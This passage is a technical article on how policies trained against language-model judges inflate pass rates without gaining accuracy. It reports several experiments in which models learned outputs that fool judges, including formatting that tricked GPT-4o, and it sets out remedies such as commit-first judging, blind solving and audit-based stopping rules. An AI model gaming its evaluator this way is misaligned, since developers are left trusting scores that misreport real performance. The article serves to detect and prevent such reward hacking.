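The first term is the share of all answers that the judge wrongly accepts, and the second is the share that it wrongly rejects. The gap reaches its maximum, 1 − *a*, when the judge accepts every answer. Inflation can therefore be greatest on hard questions, with a gap of up to 80 points for a policy that is right 20% of the time, compared with at most 5 points for one that is right 95% of the time.

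The two kinds of error can cancel, so a judge with a gap of zero can still be a poor one. If half of the answers are right, a judge with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4 has a pass rate of 0.5, which makes the gap zero, but its J is only 0.2. The audit therefore also tracks the two error rates separately.

### A pass rate that rose without accuracy

An experiment from July 2026 used this audit on a model that trained on its own verdicts. In each of two rounds, Qwen3-4B answered 128 GSM8K problems four times each, then judged the answers without seeing the solutions. Each DPO pair contained one answer it had accepted and one it had rejected. The audit used the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set, where a program can check the final number by exact match. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) later followed up on this experiment.

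Averaged over three runs, the results were:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| True accuracy | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gap | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Largest possible gap | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The judge's J ended at 0.06. Given the pass rate and accuracy, this means the judge accepted about 93% of the wrong answers. A developer who had only the judge's scores would have seen a large improvement.

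In a control run, the reward came from the answer key instead of the judge, and everything else stayed the same. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the pass rate didn't inflate, so the inflation in the original run came from training against the judge rather than from DPO itself.

Larger models had the same problem. On a sample of 128 test questions, again averaged over three runs, models that judged themselves scored as follows:

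| Policy and judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | FPR before | Pass rate after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.180 | 0.159 | 0.673 | 0.794 | 0.635 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.305 | 0.299 | 0.652 | 0.909 | 0.609 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.320 | 0.331 | 0.441 | 0.951 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.422 | 0.391 | 0.608 | 0.922 | 0.531 |

The 8-billion-parameter model was the best of the four at rejecting wrong answers before training (it had the lowest false positive rate, or FPR), but it still ended with the highest pass rate.

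### Remedies that did not work

The usual ways of improving a judge didn't prevent this failure. For example, when the judge was instructed in its prompt to work out the problem itself and reject the answer if it was uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers.

Judges that the policy had never trained against accepted many of the same answers. A Qwen judge with 14 billion parameters accepted 77% of the wrong ones. Between the two rounds, the share that a Llama judge accepted rose from 48% to 57%, and the share that a Gemma judge accepted rose from 76% to 92%. Many of these shared errors were new. After training, all three model families accepted 255 answers where they had not all accepted the policy's earlier attempt, and in 117 of these cases no judge had accepted it. Using the Llama judge for the reward still left a gap of 0.40.

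A panel that accepted an answer only if Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted it still passed 55% of the wrong answers in one run, and an average of 65% over three runs. The strictest judge alone passed 57%, so adding the other two made almost no difference. The judges' errors were correlated, as in the panels that Kohli tested.

The panel did even worse when it was used as the training reward. The share of the policy's wrong answers that it accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and its J fell from 0.36 to 0.06. For a larger Qwen judge that had no part in the reward, the share rose from 56% to 85%, while accuracy didn't change. The policy had learned to write wrong answers that all three panel judges accepted, and the larger judge accepted them too.

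### Code, selection and a second policy

The same judges also accepted wrong programs, even before any training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote solutions to 120 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and hidden unit tests determined which were correct. Qwen3-1.7B accepted 45% of its own wrong programs, Gemma-3-12B accepted 60% of them, and Qwen3-8B accepted 26%. All three judges accepted 16% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times the share expected if their errors were unrelated.

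A much stronger judge does better on a weak model's code, but may still struggle to spot its own errors. Zhang found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro could separate a 1.5-billion-parameter model's correct programs from wrong ones that had passed weak tests with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On its own programs, it scored 0.62. The two sets contained different programs, and the stronger model's errors were probably subtler, so the difference doesn't show that authorship was the cause.

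Using the judge to choose among many answers can produce the same inflation without any training. When Qwen3-1.7B chose among its own solutions to the programming problems, the gap grew from 0.20 with one solution to 0.59 with 16, while the share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the gap at 16 solutions was 0.38. The gap also depends heavily on the judge's prompt. On the same programs, a Llama judge had a gap of −0.11 with a strict prompt, because it rejected too many programs, and 0.72 with a lenient one.

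A full replication ran the same recipe five times, with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points while accuracy stayed the same, and the false positive rate rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82. Answers in these runs also became longer, and many more hit the length limit. The other two runs showed no inflation, with changes of −5.5 and −1.2 points. The same recipe can therefore fail in one run and not in another, so one clean pilot run is weak evidence that the next will be clean.

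Whether training exploits a generous checker also depends on what the checker overlooks. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain access-control decisions by citing the features that had determined them. A program could compute each explanation's true score exactly. One checker rewarded the model for citing enough features but didn't penalise irrelevant ones. By the end of training, this checker's score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In one late example, the model cited eight features when only three had determined the decision.

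A language model used as the judge did no harm in the same setting. This is evidence that not every model judge is exploitable, but the task was easy because the judge only identified which features an explanation cited, and a program did the scoring.

### Having the judge commit to an answer first

A judge can miss a wrong answer to a question it can solve. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that judges misjudged answers to between 14% and 37% of the questions they could solve themselves. In the self-play experiment, Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the GSM8K problems when it could reason freely, but it accepted most wrong answers to them. Seeing an answer seems to make the judge more likely to accept it.

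In *commit-first judging*, the judge must write down its own answer before using the answer it is judging, though the policy's answer can stay in the prompt throughout. The verdict depends only on whether the two answers match. On the pen question, the judge writes "My answer: 19" and therefore rejects the policy's answer of 21.

This cut the FPR on the trained policy's wrong answers to 0.012, from 0.719 with the prompt to recompute. The judge, questions and visible answers were the same. The sample had only 128 questions, so the 0.012 comes from about one accepted error. A Llama 3.1 8B judge gave a similar result, with J rising from 0.08 to 0.91.

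*Blind solving* goes further by hiding the policy's answer until the judge has solved the problem. In a test on all 1,319 questions, the judge accepted 97% of the right answers and about 1% of the wrong ones, for a J of 0.96. This result is the stronger one because the sample is large.

The reason is simple when each question has one right answer. To accept a wrong answer, a blind judge must have reached the same wrong answer itself. So

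FPR = (share of these questions that the judge gets wrong) × (chance that its wrong answer is the same one)

and the FPR can't exceed the judge's own error rate on the questions that the policy got wrong. A judge that solves 93% of problems should accept at most about 7% of wrong answers. The judge with the recompute prompt accepted ten times as many, so it can't have been solving the problems independently.

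A blind judge accepts a right answer only if it also solves the problem, so its TPR is its accuracy on the questions the policy got right.

Blind solving also worked as a training reward. In three runs of the self-play loop, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, which puts the true acceptance rate below 1% with 95% confidence. With ordinary verdicts as the reward, the share of wrong answers accepted on the same kind of sample rose from 65% to 89%. A Qwen3-4B judge that solved the problems blind accepted about 0.5% of the Gemma policy's wrong answers in all three runs.

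### How far the remedy reaches

The policy and the judge in these experiments were the same model, but the policy was far weaker. It had to reply in a fixed format with its reasoning mode switched off, and it got about 20% of the problems right. The judge could reason at length and got 93% right. A developer who wanted better answers from this model could have let it reason.

In normal use, policy and judge would both reason, and they would tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose the policy is right 93% of the time, and on the questions it misses, a copy of it acting as judge finds the right answer 30% of the time and repeats the same mistake 35% of the time. The judge's false positive rate is then 0.35 instead of 0.01. Such a judge could still be useful, but only as one more attempt by the policy, much like the randomly chosen attempt that Wilson and colleagues used as a reward.

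If that copy also changes during training, policy and judge can raise the reward just by agreeing, as with a majority vote.

Accuracy didn't rise with the blind-solving reward. The reward was almost always correct, but two short rounds of training on a policy that couldn't reason left little room for improvement, and even training with the answer key had added only 3 points. The experiment shows that the reward prevents inflation, but not that a model can learn much from it.

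Many models share some wrong beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If a judge missed half of the questions that the policy missed, and gave the policy's wrong answer on 87% of those, blind solving would have a false positive rate of about 0.44.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree on wrong answers more often when they come from the same company or are more accurate. When two related Llama models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 97% of the time. Random errors would match a third of the time on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. A judge that is a copy of the policy is the extreme case, so blind solving, where the judge answers the question without seeing the policy's answer,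 is least useful when both have learned the same false fact.

Small judges can get worse when they commit to their own answer first. On the programming problems, with 16 solutions to choose from, the gap fell from 0.38 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.59 to 0.64 for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. This fits Krumdick and colleagues' finding that judges do badly on questions they can't answer. *Do Before You Judge* (2025), which tested 11 models, found that the ability to answer and the ability to judge were only weakly related under ordinary prompts, but more closely related when the judge used its own answer as a reference. That makes it easier to choose a judge, but it also means that a model that is bad at solving problems becomes bad at judging solutions to them.

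### An independent test

Gozel tested commit-first judging on four small Python tasks, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs in each of 12 rounds. Half of each program's score came from visible unit tests and half from the judge, and the two best programs served as the starting point for the next round. Hidden tests showed which programs were really correct. Two of the tasks were too easy to show anything. The table gives the number of programs, out of 96, that scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests:

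| Task | Ordinary judging, two runs | Commit-first judging, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the first task, the winning program wrongly merged intervals that didn't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The ordinary judge found the faulty line, described what it did, and cited that behavior as a reason for full marks. Commit-first judging eliminated the problem.

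On the second task, the judge's solution was wrong because it accepted badly formed input. In one of the two runs, the search reproduced this mistake. Its programs ended with an evaluation score of 0.99 but scored 0.667 on the hidden tests, exactly the same as the judge's solution.

Gozel suggests that anyone planning to rely on the method first run a quick check by having the judge solve a few of the tasks several times and scoring its solutions against hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the interval task once in three tries and never solved the duration task. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and less capable model, was the better judge for the interval task. It solved the task in all three tries, and only 4 of 96 programs fooled it under ordinary judging.

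The check also suggests that luck played a part in the good result. Opus usually failed the interval task, but the solution it committed to in the recorded run happened to be correct. If it had committed to one of its wrong solutions, the search might have settled on that mistake. A developer can reduce this risk by having the judge solve each question several times and commit to the most common answer, as long as that answer is usually right.

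The study had two informative tasks and ran each twice, so it shows how the method can fail, but not how often. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. Few developers seem to use the method so far. Of 24 judge configurations in popular evaluation packages where it could be used, none had the judge commit to its own solution first, and nine told the judge to work through the problem with the answer already in view.

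### Tasks without a single right answer

Commit-first judging needs answers that a program or model can match, and two good essays on the same subject rarely match. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) shows the problem with comparing them anyway. On factual questions with one correct answer, a judge with the reference answer reached a balanced accuracy of 0.92, compared with 0.65 for a judge with no evidence. On summaries of news articles, a judge with a reference summary instead of the article scored 0.55, no better than a judge with no evidence. The reference was only one of many acceptable summaries, and the judge marked correct sentences as errors because they differed from it. A judge's own essay would have the same limitation and would probably contain more errors.

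The closest equivalent for open-ended work is to have the judge commit to criteria before it sees any response. A judge that writes its rubric after reading the responses may miss a requirement that all of them fail. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a model writes the rubric from the task alone, then uses programs to check the requirements they can measure, such as length.

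Criteria fixed in advance can still reward the wrong things. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tested 11 automatic rubric generators and found that their rubrics favoured rule-breaking answers over honest ones in 8% to 26% of cases. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a stronger judge reduced exploitation but didn't end it. When a rubric left out important kinds of failure, judges using it preferred the trained model, but judges without a rubric preferred the model from before training.

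Another option is to have a second model argue against the answer, so that the judge sees possible errors before it decides. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that such an opponent makes it harder for a policy to fool the judge. This can help where answers can't be matched, but the judge would still accept an error that neither it nor the opponent recognises.

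### How often to check

Checks need to be frequent because a run can fail within a few dozen steps. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a Qwen3-4B model whose judged accuracy on a set of factual questions jumped from about 5% to 95% near step 400. Only 6.7% of the answers marked correct contained the reference answer. The model had learned to use headings and bullet points in a style that GPT-4o, the judge, marked as correct. Gupta and Joshi describe a slower failure in a majority-vote run, where the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% over roughly 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

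Where a program can compare answers with an answer key, checking every 20 steps takes little compute. For open-ended tasks, a second, stronger judge can do the frequent checks, and people can grade a smaller sample. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, used a second judge this way when they trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions. The score from the second judge peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The second judge cost about 20 times as much per token as the training judge, which is affordable for a check but not for every training answer.

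Yang and colleagues point out that the second judge can also be wrong. A constant bias in it couldn't make its score fall while the first judge's score rises, so that pattern is a good warning sign. But if both scores rise, that is weak reassurance, because the policy may have learned to make errors that both judges accept, as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiment. People therefore have to grade some of the outputs themselves.

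Every check needs new answers from the current policy. Some monitoring systems instead have the judge rescore a fixed set of old, human-labelled answers. *Who Drifted* (2026) explains that the results on such a set can change only if the judge changes, so they can't be used to detect new kinds of error by the policy.

A judge's measured error rates also go out of date as the policy changes. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared successive versions of coding agents and found that correcting a new version's pass rate with the judge's error rates on the old version increased the average error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Judges also accepted a larger share of failed programs from more capable agents. So the FPR may rise during training even if the policy isn't exploiting the judge, because the policy's remaining errors are harder to spot.

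### When to stop

*EvalStop* (2026) proposes stopping a run after a set number of consecutive declines in a held-out score and keeping the best earlier version. The number should be chosen with care, because declines can also occur by chance. If accuracy is flat and the measurements vary at random, any four consecutive scores have a 1 in 24 chance of being in falling order, so a run with 30 checks would show three consecutive declines about once.

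Testing for a significant change at every check has a similar problem. With 30 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) and *Who Drifted* recommend *anytime-valid* tests, which keep the overall false-alarm rate fixed however often the developer checks. A developer who knows the number of checks in advance can instead divide the 5% by that number. For 30 checks, this means acting only on changes of more than about 3.1 standard errors.

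For the main self-play run, 400 audited answers per check would make this margin about 0.11 for a change in the gap, and 100 answers would make it about 0.22. The actual rise was 0.22, so the larger sample would have caught it easily and the smaller one might have missed it. A workable rule for a run with 30 checks of 400 answers is:

1. Stop if true accuracy has fallen by more than the margin since any earlier check, and confirm the fall on a second set of labelled questions.
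2. Stop if the gap has grown by more than the margin and accuracy has not risen.
3. Stop if J is no longer clearly above zero, whatever the pass rate is.
4. Go back to the version with the highest audited accuracy, and measure it again on labelled questions that played no part in the choice, because the best of 30 noisy scores is usually too high.

Before restarting, the developer should read the wrong answers that the judge accepted and test whether the judge can solve those questions itself. If it can, commit-first judging or blind solving is the obvious next step. If it can't, the developer needs correct answers from another source, and the choice of which problems to label matters. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose at random.

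Labels can also correct the update directly. Moya and colleagues used them to make the accepted errors less probable without slowing the growth of the pass rate, which moved probability from wrong answers to right ones. In the digit task, 95.2% of answers were correct with labels for a quarter of the accepted answers, compared with 2.2% without labels. Any labels used this way become part of the reward, so the audit needs a separate set.
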